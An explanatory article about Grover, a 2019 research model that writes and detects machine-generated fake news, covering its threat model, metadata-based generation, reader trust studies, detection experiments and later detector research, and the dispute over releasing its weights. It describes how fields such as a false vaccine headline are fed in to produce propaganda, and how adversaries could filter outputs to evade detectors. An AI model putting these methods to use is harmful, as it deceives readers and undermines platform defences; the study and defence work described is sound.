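# Grover and the threat of machine-written fake news

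## The imagined propagandist and the model built to imitate one

Grover is a language model that writes news articles on request. Seven researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, built it in 2019 to study what they called neural fake news, meaning deliberately false stories that a language model writes in the format of news. The name stands for "Generating aRticles by Only Viewing mEtadata Records". Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) described the model in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* in May of that year and presented it in December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They also adapted Grover to detect its own writing, and it did this better than the other detectors they tried.

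In 2019 people still wrote most fake news by hand, but Yejin Choi, who led the project, told GeekWire that machine-written fake news would arrive soon. This expectation came largely from GPT-2, a language model that the research company OpenAI had announced that February. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed misleading news articles first among the model's possible malicious uses, and the company at first released only a much smaller version. Zellers and colleagues wanted to work out the attack and a defence against it before anyone tried it at scale.

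A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it has one task: given the tokens so far, to put a probability on every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole document of N tokens:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until it gives real text a high probability. To write, a program draws a token from the model's distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end. OpenAI trained GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 8 million web pages with this objective alone. The objective doesn't measure whether text is true, so a model trained on enough health stories can produce another one that names a university and quotes a professor,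 whether or not the study it describes exists.

### What the propagandist needs

In computer security, a threat model describes what an attacker wants, can do and cannot do. Zellers and colleagues framed their threat model as a game between an adversary, which produces fake stories, and a verifier, which tries to sort them from real ones.

Grover's developers based their imagined adversary's motives on those of people who already made fake news. Some wanted advertising revenue from clicks, while others wanted to promote a particular message. Those seeking money need stories that will spread, and propagandists need stories that support their message, so neither group has much use for a machine that writes plausible news on arbitrary subjects. Zellers wrote in *Why We Released Grover*, an essay published in The Gradient later in 2019, that propaganda has to be "tightly on-message" to be useful.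 Most of Grover's design follows from that requirement.

The stories also have to get past both human readers and the verifier. The verifier has as much real news as it can use, but only a few fake stories from any one adversary. This matched how platforms worked. When a platform blocked an account, it could train a detector on that account's stories, but it had no such examples from a newly opened account. Zellers and colleagues expected an arms race, with better detectors leading to better fakes. They did not expect fact-checkers to solve the problem, because people are prone to believe false stories that fit their view of the world.

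The game covers only attacks in which the adversary generates an entire text-only news article from scratch. It leaves out fake comments, chatbots, fabricated images and video, and real articles in which someone has changed a few sentences. Zellers and colleagues list all of these as threats that researchers ought to study. Leaving out edited articles seems the most awkward omission for detecting machine writing, since a machine would have written only the few false sentences in a mostly human text.

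In the threat model, the verifier separates real news from fake, but in the experiments it separates human writing from machine writing. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), the area chair, who is the senior referee, made this the primary objection, and contrasted an accurate, automatically written summary of a basketball game with a hostile article meant to misinform. Zellers and colleagues grant that machines can write truthful news, and their own data included sites that do so by filling in templates. The mismatch does little harm within the game, because everything the adversary generates is meant to deceive. On a real platform, a filter for machine writing would block the basketball summary and let through a lie written by a person.

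### How Grover writes an article

GPT-2 was a poor tool for this adversary. Users usually steered it by typing an opening for it to continue. Zellers and colleagues thought this heavy-handed, and noted that each article then begins with human writing, which may leave its own statistical traces.

Grover treats an article as five fields: the domain (the web address of the outlet, which stands in for its house style), the date, the authors, the headline and the body. The thing to learn is then the joint distribution of the five,

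p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

that is, how probable any given combination of them is. Someone who had this distribution could fix whichever fields they liked and draw the others to match. But a language model works from left to right, so the fields have to come in some order, and the choice of order turns out to be a real difficulty.

If the fields always come in the order above, the model can write a body to suit a headline but cannot readily write a headline to suit a body, because the headline always came first in training. The adversary also cannot simply leave the author blank, because skipping a field properly means adding up the probabilities over every possible author (marginalization), which takes far too much computation. The opposite policy is to train on the fields in every order, but the model would then have to handle all 5! = 120 orders of the five fields.

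Zellers and colleagues found a more efficient way. For each training article, they split the fields at random into two groups, kept the standard order within each group, and trained the model to predict the first group followed by the second. One article might be ordered as domain, date and body, then authors and headline. The model learns from such cases to supply a byline and headline for an existing body. Because each field goes into one of two groups, there are at most 2⁵ = 32 arrangements to learn. They also dropped each field with a probability of 10 per cent, so that the model would practise with incomplete instructions. For 35 per cent of the time, they dropped everything except the body, so that it could also write with no instructions.

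Each field has its own opening and closing markers. To generate a field, a program puts the fields the adversary has supplied in sequence, adds the opening marker of the field to be generated, and samples tokens until the closing marker appears.

Zellers and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a false claim about vaccines. The adversary supplies a domain, wired.com, a date, May 29, 2019, and a headline, "New Research Shows that Vaccines Cause Autism", but no author. Grover first writes the entire body, which opens with invented research from the University of California, Davis, and then makes up a byline, Justin Furillo. Finally, the program discards the adversary's headline and has Grover write a new one from everything else. The new headline, "Vaccines Might Be a Bigger Threat to Your Child's Future Than You Realized", is less blunt and closer to what a magazine might run.

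The quality of the text also depends on how the program draws tokens. If it always follows the most probable path, long texts become dull and repetitive. If it draws from the whole distribution, it occasionally picks a very unlikely word, and the text drifts off topic. In nucleus sampling, also called top-p, the program considers only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p at each step. Zellers and colleagues used this method, with p set at 0.96 for the articles shown to human raters.

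Grover's articles are convincing at a glance but less so when read to the end. A longer sample on vaccines and autism begins by reporting that measles vaccination raises the risk of autism more than fivefold, but an invented scientist later says that early vaccination should reduce the risk by 33 per cent. In another sample, dated May 2019, the House votes to impeach Donald Trump, who promises to veto the resolution, which a president cannot do. Paul Ryan is still Speaker in the article, although he had left the post in January. GeekWire's staff asked for a story about Microsoft buying Nintendo and called the result "eerily realistic", though it said that Microsoft prefers to stay away from hardware and gave the Xbox as the classic example. These slips hardly matter to a hoaxer who wants a click, but a propagandist would need someone to read the copy, because an anti-vaccine article that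 recommends the vaccine undermines its own message.

### Data, size and cost

No large collection of news articles with their metadata existed, so Zellers and colleagues made one and named it RealNews. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, kept the 5,000 news domains that Google News indexed, and used a software library to extract the body and metadata from each page. After they removed duplicates, 120 gigabytes of text remained. They trained the model on articles from December 2016 to March 2019 and tested it on articles from April 2019, much as a real adversary would use a model on news published after its training period.

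Grover uses the same architecture as GPT-2 and comes in three sizes. Grover-Base has 124 million parameters, Grover-Large has 355 million, and Grover-Mega has 1.5 billion, the same number as the largest GPT-2.

To check that the metadata helped, they measured perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text. It is computed from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

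perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Grover-Mega scored 8.7 on the bodies of the April articles when it had the full metadata. Metadata lowered perplexity by 0.6 to 0.9 points across the three model sizes, so the outlet, date, byline and headline do help the model predict the body, though modestly.

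The gap to GPT-2 was much wider, with GPT-2 models scoring more than five points worse than Grover at the two smaller sizes. A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether this result was obvious, since Grover had trained on news and GPT-2 on web pages of all kinds, and it more or less is. The comparison shows the value of training on the right sort of text, but has little bearing on the five-field design.

Grover-Mega cost only about $35,000 to build. Training took two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, about 20 passes through the corpus. At $0.30 per core-hour, Zellers and colleagues put the cost of training at about $25,000. Extracting the data from Common Crawl cost another $10,000 in cloud computing. The total covers one successful run. A propagandist would also have to pay for salaries and failed attempts, and find people with the skill to run a job of that size.

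Even so, the estimate supports the conclusion Zellers and colleagues drew from it, that real adversaries could already afford such a model. In The Gradient, Zellers went further and argued that a serious adversary would skip Grover and train a much larger model. He also conceded that Grover was "not autonomous" and that adversaries would need a great deal of human labour to direct it, which would make labour the main expense of machine propaganda in 2019.

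### How readers rated the articles

The best-known result about Grover as a writer comes from a rating study. Zellers and colleagues assembled four classes of article, with 100 in each:

- human-written news from seven mainstream outlets, among them Reuters, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*
- Grover's articles from the metadata of such news
- human-written propaganda from Breitbart, Infowars, WND, Big League Politics and Natural News
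- Grover's articles from the metadata of the propaganda, with a new headline at the end, as in the vaccine example

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated each article from 1 to 3 on style, content and overall trustworthiness. Grover's news rated lower than human-written news, but its propaganda rated higher than the human originals. The propaganda averaged 2.42 for trustworthiness when Grover wrote it and 2.19 when humans did, a statistically significant difference. Zellers and colleagues titled the section "Humans are Easily Fooled by Grover-written Propaganda".

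That heading is strong for a rise of 0.23 on a three-point scale, and the wording of the questions further weakens its claim. To rate trustworthiness, the workers answered the question "Does the article read like it comes from a trustworthy source?" Nobody asked them whether the article was true, whether they believed it, or whether a machine had written it.

Before the paper appeared at NeurIPS, one reviewer suggested that style might fool people more than content does, and that a human who rewrote propaganda in the manner of the *New York Times* might get the same rise in score. In their reply, which NeurIPS also published, the authors agreed that the trust question "emphasizes style", but they pointed to the content question as the check on substance, since raters had found human and machine propaganda equally sensible. The reviewer was more worried after reading the reply. The final paper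 describes the content question as asking whether the content is believable, but the form that workers saw asked only whether it made sense. The possible answers ranged from reading coherently to having no idea what the author was trying to say, so a clearly written lie would get the top score.

Later evidence on how such workers read supports the reviewer. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, had 780 people on Mechanical Turk judge whether a person or a machine had written short texts, and asked for their reasons. In a sample of 150 explanations about texts by people or by GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, 47 per cent of the points raised concerned form, such as spelling and tone, and 25 per cent concerned content. Agreement between raters was close to zero. Guessing who wrote a text is not the same as judging whether to trust it, but people who skim for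 tone in the first task probably do so in the second.

There are also signs that Grover wrote its propaganda in a more respectable style. In their reply, Zellers and colleagues say they kept propaganda sites out of Grover's training data. Grover had therefore not learned the house style of Infowars, and when given that domain it would presumably write in the style of ordinary news. The paper prints only one rated pair of propaganda articles. Raters gave the original, a Natural News piece against fluoride in drinking water, 1.7 for trustworthiness. For Grover's version, the researchers kept the original headline as the prompt but changed the outlet to the *Huffington Post*, and the score rose to 2.7. It is unclear whether they made the same change throughout the study. The paper describes the articles as written from the propaganda metadata, but the reply attributes the result to news "in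 a propaganda style" looking less trustworthy, which suggests that the machine versions were in some other style.

Zellers and colleagues tested whether Grover had scored well by ignoring its instructions and writing harmless news. They asked raters how well each body matched its headline. Human propaganda averaged 2.85 out of 3 and Grover's 2.64, so Grover mostly kept to the subject. But an article can keep to its subject without staying on-message. The fluoride article opens with praise that Natural News would not have run, calling fluoride the "gold standard" in tooth care and a safe ingredient. It turns against fluoride a few lines later and ends with a warning about "the fluoride vaccine".

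The same reviewer also complained that the propaganda sites mixed outlets known for misinformation with outlets known for strong politics, and that the politics were all right-wing. The authors replied that the list included "extreme-left websites like naturalnews.com", but Natural News is a far-right site, so the reply doesn't answer the complaint. The choice of sites affects how to interpret the scores, because a rater who dislikes Breitbart's politics may mark its articles down for that alone, and a rewrite in a neutral voice would remove the political cues. The study can't separate that effect from any skill Grover has at deception, and it offers no evidence about left-wing propaganda.

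The propagandist wants to change what people believe, which is different from winning their trust in a source. Later experiments measured this change directly. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 24.4 per cent of people who had read no article agreed with the propagandist's claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who had read the human original and 43.5 per cent of those who had read GPT-3's version.

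## Can a generator catch its own writing?

Readers were poor judges of Grover's propaganda, so Zellers and colleagues turned to software as the verifier. They built detectors from several language models, trained them all on the same articles, and compared how often each could tell Grover's writing from a journalist's.

### The contest

Grover generated bodies for 10,000 news articles from April 2019, and another 10,000 real articles served as the human-written examples. Each detector trained on 5,000 articles of each kind. Of the rest, 2,000 were used for tuning and 8,000 for the final test. Under the threat model, the verifier would have far fewer fakes to train on.

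To turn Grover into a detector, the researchers added a special token to the end of the article and took the model's internal state at that point, a list of numbers that depends on all the text before it. A small extra layer uses this list to classify the article as human-written or machine-written. The researchers did much the same with GPT-2 and with BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions at once and that people mostly use to classify text. They also tested FastText, a far simpler program that works from words and short phrases.

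The Grover model that wrote the articles had trained for 800,000 steps, and the Grover detector started from a copy saved at step 700,000 of the same run. Zellers and colleagues used the earlier copy to limit the overlap between the two. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper could not see how this would limit it, and the doubt seems fair, since the two models share an architecture, training data and presumably most of what they had learned. A platform would have a detector so closely matched to the generator only if the propagandist used a model that the platform also had.

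The detectors took two kinds of test. In the paired version, a detector saw a real article and a machine-written one with the same metadata, and had to give the machine-written one the higher probability of being a machine's work. In the unpaired version it saw one article and had to label it. All the detectors found pairs easier. A platform sees articles one at a time, though, so the unpaired figures matter more. Here are the main ones against Grover-Mega, where guessing would score 50 per cent:

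| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover-Large | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 68.0% |

The paper's abstract reports 92 per cent accuracy for Grover and 73 per cent for the best existing detectors, and concludes that the best defence against Grover is Grover. But Grover-Mega is more than four times as large as each of the last three detectors in the table. It beat GPT-2 by 21.5 points, and it beat Grover-Large, which differs from it only in size, by 12.1. The remaining 9.4 points separate Grover-Large from a GPT-2 of equal size. Training on news may account for some of those, although BERT-Large did slightly worse than GPT-2 even after the researchers had adapted it to news. The comparison included no rival of Grover-Mega's size, 1.5 billion parameters, because OpenAI did not release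 its largest GPT-2 until that November.

The 73 per cent doesn't match the table either, where the best rival scores 70.1. The method for choosing the sampling settings differs between versions of the paper, so the figure may come from older runs. The discrepancy matters little, since correcting it would make Grover look slightly better.

Detection accuracy depended on the relative size of the two models. It was roughly 90 per cent when the writer and the detector were Grovers of equal size, above 98 per cent when the detector was larger, and below 81 per cent when the writer was larger. A platform would therefore detect fake articles less reliably if its opponent had the larger model.

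Zellers and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, in which only a few of the detector's 5,000 fake training articles came from Grover-Mega and the rest came from a smaller Grover. With 16 to 256 articles from Grover-Mega and the rest from Grover-Large, accuracy was about 78 per cent. Without the Grover-Large articles, it stayed near 50 per cent. Accuracy rose to 92 per cent as the share of Grover-Mega articles grew. In the main test, only a detector of Grover-Mega's size reached that level, which suggests that this experiment limited the supply of Grover-Mega articles but still used a detector of the same size.

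### The traces that sampling leaves

To explain why Grover should be good at detecting its own writing, Zellers and colleagues start with how such models learn. In training, Grover always predicts the next token of a human text. When it writes, it has to continue its own text, so an odd word early on becomes part of the context for everything after it. Researchers call this mismatch between training and writing exposure bias.

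"Defending Against Neural Fake News" measured Grover-Mega's perplexity at each position in an article. Text that Grover had sampled freely from its whole distribution had a higher perplexity than human text, and the gap widened as the articles went on. Free sampling therefore drifts away from human language in a way that a detector can pick up.

Nucleus sampling reduces the drift by cutting off the unlikely words, but the cut leaves a trace of its own. Human writers do use unlikely words. Suppose that Grover's probabilities fit human usage well, so that each token of a human article falls within the likeliest 96 per cent with probability 0.96, and suppose for simplicity that the tokens are independent. The chance that a human article of n tokens never leaves the top 96 per cent is then

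0.96ⁿ

If each token (a word or word piece) in a human article has a 4 per cent chance of coming from the unlikely tail, the chance that a 100-token article contains no tail tokens is about 1.7 per cent. For 1,024 tokens, the length of Grover's training sequences, the chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is effectively zero. A human article of that length would contain about 41 tail tokens, while one generated by nucleus sampling with p at 0.96 would contain none.

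A detector can use the missing tail only if it can estimate roughly where the tail begins, which depends on the generator's probabilities. Grover can estimate this better than BERT can, and Zellers and colleagues think this may be why it was the better detector. Some indirect evidence supports them. Detection was hardest at intermediate settings, where the drift and the missing tail are both faint, and the hardest setting for BERT-Large was well away from the hardest one for Grover-Large. But they did not establish which features the trained detector used, and the reviewer who had questioned the two snapshots criticized this too.

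### Does the detector have to be the generator?

The same reviewer objected to the paper calling its main result "counterintuitive" and did not find it surprising. Another reviewer summed up the result as "it takes a thief to catch a thief" and expected that a GPT-2 trained on news would likewise beat Grover at detecting GPT-2's own articles. That reviewer wanted to see every pairing of several generators and detectors tested.

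In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's November 2019 report on its release of GPT-2, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues described a detector based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. RoBERTa does not generate text, and it shares neither GPT-2's architecture nor its way of dividing text into tokens. It still detected text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95 per cent accuracy, and it consistently beat a GPT-2 of equal size that had received the same kind of training. This suggests that a detector does not need access to the generator's probabilities. Solaiman and colleagues called their findings "in part contrary" to Grover's.

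GPT-2's probabilities were also tested as a detector, with no further training. On text sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, their accuracy was between 83 and 85 per cent. A simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in a text was at least 93 per cent accurate.

Solaiman and colleagues thought that non-generating models do better because their architecture can be chosen more freely, for instance to read in both directions. But BERT also reads in both directions, and it was worse than Grover at detecting Grover's text. The two tests also used different material (OpenAI's used general web text), and neither team tested RoBERTa against Grover. The OpenAI result therefore shows that a generator isn't always the best detector of its own text, but it doesn't settle whether Grover was.

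Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, came much closer to testing every direction, with 23 models as detectors and 15 as writers. They trained no classifiers. Their method makes small changes to a text x, such as replacing a few words, and compares the probability a model gives to the original with the average for k altered versions:

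d(x) = log p(x) − (1/k) × Σ log p(x̃ᵢ)

A model's own writing tends to be at a small peak in the probability the model assigns to text, so almost any change makes it less likely and d is high. Human writing is at such a peak less often. The researchers scored each detector by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random machine text above a random human one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

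On average, models did best on their own text. But OPT-125M, a small model from Facebook, came within 0.07 of self-detection across all the generators, and it was far better than larger OPT models at detecting text from other models. Its AUC on text from ChatGPT was 0.81, against 0.58 for the version with 6.7 billion parameters. Large models gave high scores only to text from models of about their own size or larger, while small models gave high scores to text from a wider range of models. In the Grover study, larger detectors did better. The results probably differ because the methods do. Grover's detectors learned from thousands of labelled examples, and extra capacity helps with that.

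A detector's accuracy depends heavily on which generators' text it was trained on. Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, trained classifiers on news-style text from a range of generators. Detectors averaged 94.1 per cent accuracy on the generator they were trained on, and often did nearly as well on a larger model of the same family. No detector trained on a single generator worked on all the others. A detector trained on pooled examples from every generator except GPT-3 and GPT-4 was 42.7 per cent accurate on GPT-4's news, which is worse than guessing.

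A weaker form of Grover's result still holds. A trained detector needs text from the generator it is meant to detect, or from a closely related one, and having the generator is one way to get as much of that text as needed. Having it may also bring a small further advantage, as the averages for self-detection suggest. But the detector can be a different model, and one that doesn't generate text may work better.

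### Machine-written is not the same as false

All of these experiments are about who wrote a text. The area chair's main objection to Zellers and colleagues' paper was that this is a different question from whether the text is true. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested that objection experimentally in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, with Grover-Mega as the detector.

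Researchers first had Grover answer questions about CNN articles. They discarded the 29 per cent of answers that made no sense, labelled the rest by hand as true or false, and trained the Grover-Mega detector to tell them apart. It got 71 per cent right, compared with 51 per cent for always choosing the more common label. Even that overstates its ability to detect false answers, because they tended to be longer, and a classifier that looked only at length got 56 per cent right. On answers of up to ten words, Grover-Mega's accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

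The second test used articles from the *New York Times* with two negations changed in each, one "not" or "no" added and another deleted. Grover-Mega distinguished the altered articles from the originals 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. With ten negations changed, it reached only 65 per cent.

The detector was good at telling machine writing from human writing. After training on examples of each kind, it scored 94 per cent on whole articles by GPT-2 and 95 per cent on human articles to which GPT-2 had added a single sentence. On the CNN questions, it separated Grover's answers from human ones 83 per cent of the time. So a detector can detect a little machine writing in a human article, at least when it has trained on that kind of mixture, but it cannot tell whether the added sentence is false.

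Schuster and colleagues' explanation is that people write differently when they are lying, which earlier research had used to catch them, whereas a language model produces true and false sentences in the same way. A volunteer with access to outside sources did much better on the CNN answers than another volunteer who, like the detector, had only the text. With one person in each condition, this is weak evidence, but it suggests, as one would expect, that checking the claims helps. Zellers and colleagues had themselves recognised that their detectors relied on patterns in the language "rather than evidence", and they recommended that future ones draw on knowledge about the world.

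### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Machine authorship is a weaker sign of deception than it might have been in 2019, because honest newsrooms, which made little use of language models then, use them now. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2 per cent as AI-generated and another 3.9 per cent as a mixture of human and AI text, about 9.1 per cent in all. The share was highest in weather reports, at 27.7 per cent, and much higher at small local papers than at large national ones. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, only seven disclosed the use of AI.

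Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, so the tool's accuracy needs outside support. Russell and colleagues cite a separate evaluation that put its false-positive rate, the share of human texts it wrongly flags, at 0.08 per cent. They also compared its labels with those of its competitor GPTZero on 1,000 of the news articles, and the two agreed on 88.2 per cent. Most disagreements were over articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated. The mixed labels deserve more caution than the others. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, a 2026 study, found that both products had very low false-positive rates on essays that predated ChatGPT, but much higher rates when a "mixed" label counted as AI use.

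The most informative recent test is in Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 language models rewrite scientific abstracts that predated ChatGPT, then gave the detector Pangram 400 rewrites from each model and 5,000 human originals. Pangram wrongly flagged one of the originals (0.02 per cent), but it passed 6.5 per cent of GPT-5's rewrites as human, and 79.8 per cent of those from Muse-Glimmer, a recent model from Meta. Rewritten human abstracts are probably harder to detect than invented news stories, so the miss rates may not carry over to propaganda.

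Nakajima and Mizuno also trained detectors based on RoBERTa. When set to flag 1 per cent of human abstracts, these typically caught 99.9 per cent of rewrites from the model they were trained on. Most detectors trained only on earlier models from the same company still caught over 85 per cent, but the rate fell to 26.6 per cent for GPT-5 and 3.8 per cent for Muse-Glimmer. Grover's developers had found that training on text from a weaker related model helps. It usually still does, until a company changes how its models write, and outsiders cannot predict when that will happen. People who try to evade detectors can often succeed, so results on unaltered text are a best case.

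Low false-positive rates matter so much because most articles are not fakes. If b is the share of fakes among all articles, t the share of fakes that a detector catches and f its false-positive rate, the share of its flags that are correct is

(b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Zellers and colleagues' 92 per cent accuracy is an average over equal numbers of human and machine articles. A platform might instead receive 100,000 articles a day, of which 1,000 are machine-written fakes and the rest are honest human work. If the detector does equally well on both kinds, it would catch 920 of the fakes but also flag 7,920 honest articles, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. No platform could delete articles on that basis, and Zellers and colleagues said that people would have to stay involved because the detector might flag real news.

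With Pangram's rate of one false alarm in 5,000, the same platform would wrongly flag about 20 articles a day. Nearly all its flags would be correct, even if it missed most of the fakes. This is a much better test of whether a machine wrote an article than was available in 2019.

Now suppose that 9.1 per cent of the 99,000 honest articles also contain AI text, as in Russell and colleagues' newspapers. A perfect detector of machine writing would flag all 1,000 fakes and about 9,000 articles from ordinary newsrooms, so once again only one flag in ten would point to a fake. The other nine would point to articles that may contain mistakes but are not propaganda. A flag would still carry some information about accuracy, because Russell and colleagues found invented claims 8.2 times as often in AI-generated articles as in human ones.

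## The decision to release Grover

Zellers and colleagues concluded from their detection results that Grover was the best defence against the fake news it could generate, and that defenders therefore needed a copy of it. Three months earlier, OpenAI had refused to publish the full GPT-2 because people might misuse it.

### Two models in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It held back the data, the training code and the larger models' weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run and adapt a model. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* described this as the first known case of a major research organisation keeping AI work secret for safety reasons, and reported that other researchers accused OpenAI of a media stunt. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was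 not sure the decision was right. It knew that some groups could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did and gain time for discussion.

In May OpenAI settled on staged release, putting out larger versions step by step while watching for misuse. It published one with 355 million parameters and shared the two largest versions with selected partners.

The Grover paper appeared at the end of that month. In June its developers published the code and the smaller models, and began giving Grover-Mega to researchers who applied. More than 30 teams received it. OpenAI released a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters in August. On 17 September, Grover's developers let anyone download Grover-Mega, on the grounds that several months had passed and other large language models were already public. Grover-Mega, which was the same size as the largest GPT-2 and could write fake news to order, had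 been online for seven weeks when OpenAI published that model on 5 November.

The two teams therefore behaved more alike than the argument between them suggests. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted" (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). The teams differed mainly in how they treated other researchers. Any research team could apply for Grover-Mega, whereas most academics got each version of GPT-2 on the same day as the public. This upset many of them, according to Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI laboratories share their work.

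OpenAI did learn from the delay. Its partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI found no strong evidence of actual misuse but conceded that it could not know of every threat. For most of the period the public had only the smaller versions, so the lack of such evidence offered limited reassurance about the largest.

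### Zellers's three premises

Zellers defended Grover's release in The Gradient, arguing that the model could do little damage, that serious adversaries could build a better one, and that defenders needed the weights to do their work.

Zellers thought Grover fairly harmless because it wrote long texts on complicated subjects, which gives readers and software more chances to detect mistakes. His evidence included HellaSwag, an earlier test from his group in which a program chooses the most sensible way to continue a passage. The best programs struggled only when the continuations were at most two sentences long. Grover, by contrast, recognised its own news articles with 92 to 97 per cent accuracy, depending on the assumptions about the adversary. It also recognised 96 per cent of GPT-2's articles without having trained on any. Because Grover also needed a lot of human direction, Zellers doubted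 that existing generators could do significant damage.

That reasoning applies much less to short comments than to long articles. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, worried especially that comments could be used for astroturfing, or faking popular support. People could spot the fake comments in the American dispute over net neutrality because they followed almost the same templates, but a language model could write endless different ones. A two-sentence comment also leaves the model little room to contradict itself. Zelikman added that fake news had never needed to be consistent, as long as the text roughly repeated the headline. Grover's threat model did not include comments, but someone with its weights could presumably retrain it to write them.

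The claim that adversaries could build their own models had support from outside Zellers's team. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of training GPT-2 the day after its announcement. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) put it at about $50,000 for a month of rented computing, and perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could do it with about $20,000 of hardware. Howard thought a foreign government was the most likely culprit, and such sums would not stop one. Withholding the model would mainly keep it from small organisations, including those that might work on defences. But he also valued the few months of "breathing room" that a delay would bring, and he ended by saying that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

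This premise is weak because it focuses on the most capable attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, for which they interviewed Zellers, pointed out that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a published model but could not have made one. A small political consultancy might gain a lot from a free copy of Grover, while a government with its own engineers gains little. Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Because every team can say this, they wanted researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make.

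### Would the weights have helped defenders?

The premise about defenders fits badly with the one about adversaries. Zellers most feared an adversary who trained a model larger than Grover-Mega, but the released weights would have protected least against that adversary, because defenders would have had the smaller model. Zellers and colleagues concluded in their paper that Grover detects fake news well "even when the generator is much larger", but their own figures do not support this. Against Grover-Mega, accuracy was 79.5 per cent for Grover-Large and 71.3 per cent for Grover-Base, which is a twelfth of Grover-Mega's size.

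OpenAI responded to the Grover argument in its report on the GPT-2 release, saying that releasing a model also enables misuse and that defences are not impenetrable. In August it had estimated that a working detection system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate across many kinds of generator. Its own research found that existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s, and did worse when the generator had been fine-tuned. An attacker could also generate many versions of a story and keep only those that a detector passed. When OpenAI published a detector in November, it acknowledged that this would help adversaries evade detection. Grover's published code would help them in the same way, because it showed how to turn the model into a detector.

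There were also ways to help defenders without releasing the weights. Zellers considered an online environment in which researchers could query a model but not inspect it, but expected it either to allow misuse or to hinder research. OpenAI had tried something simpler in May, when it published about 250,000 text samples from each version of GPT-2 at each sampling setting, including the versions it was still withholding. A detector can learn from such samples without sharing the generator's weights, as OpenAI's RoBERTa detector later showed. But a fixed collection cannot provide text from a model that an attacker has adapted. To study that, researchers have to adapt the model themselves. This seems the best remaining reason to give researchers the weights, as Zellers's team did in June, but it has little bearing on whether everyone should have them.

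### The argument over secrecy

Both camps drew on ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the custom of warning a program's maker about a flaw and publishing the details once a fix is ready. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, objected that believable fake text has no maker who could be warned and then fix the problem. The EFF argued that society as a whole has to adapt and should therefore know as much as possible.

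Shevlane and Dafoe started from a similar difference but reached a conclusion closer to OpenAI's. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because they can write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely and installs automatically. Readers cannot install a patch against fake news. The EFF was right that OpenAI had misused the term, but without a patch, defenders have less to gain from publication. This weakens Zellers's case more than OpenAI's, because he relied on the security field's experience of studying attacks in order to stop them.

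The EFF's other complaints are valid whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full GPT-2 before it told the research community anything, which led to headlines including one about bracing for the "robot apocalypse". It had listed general risks but published no rigorous assessment of them, and outsiders who wanted to do their own could not get the model. The EFF asked OpenAI to at least give academics full access.

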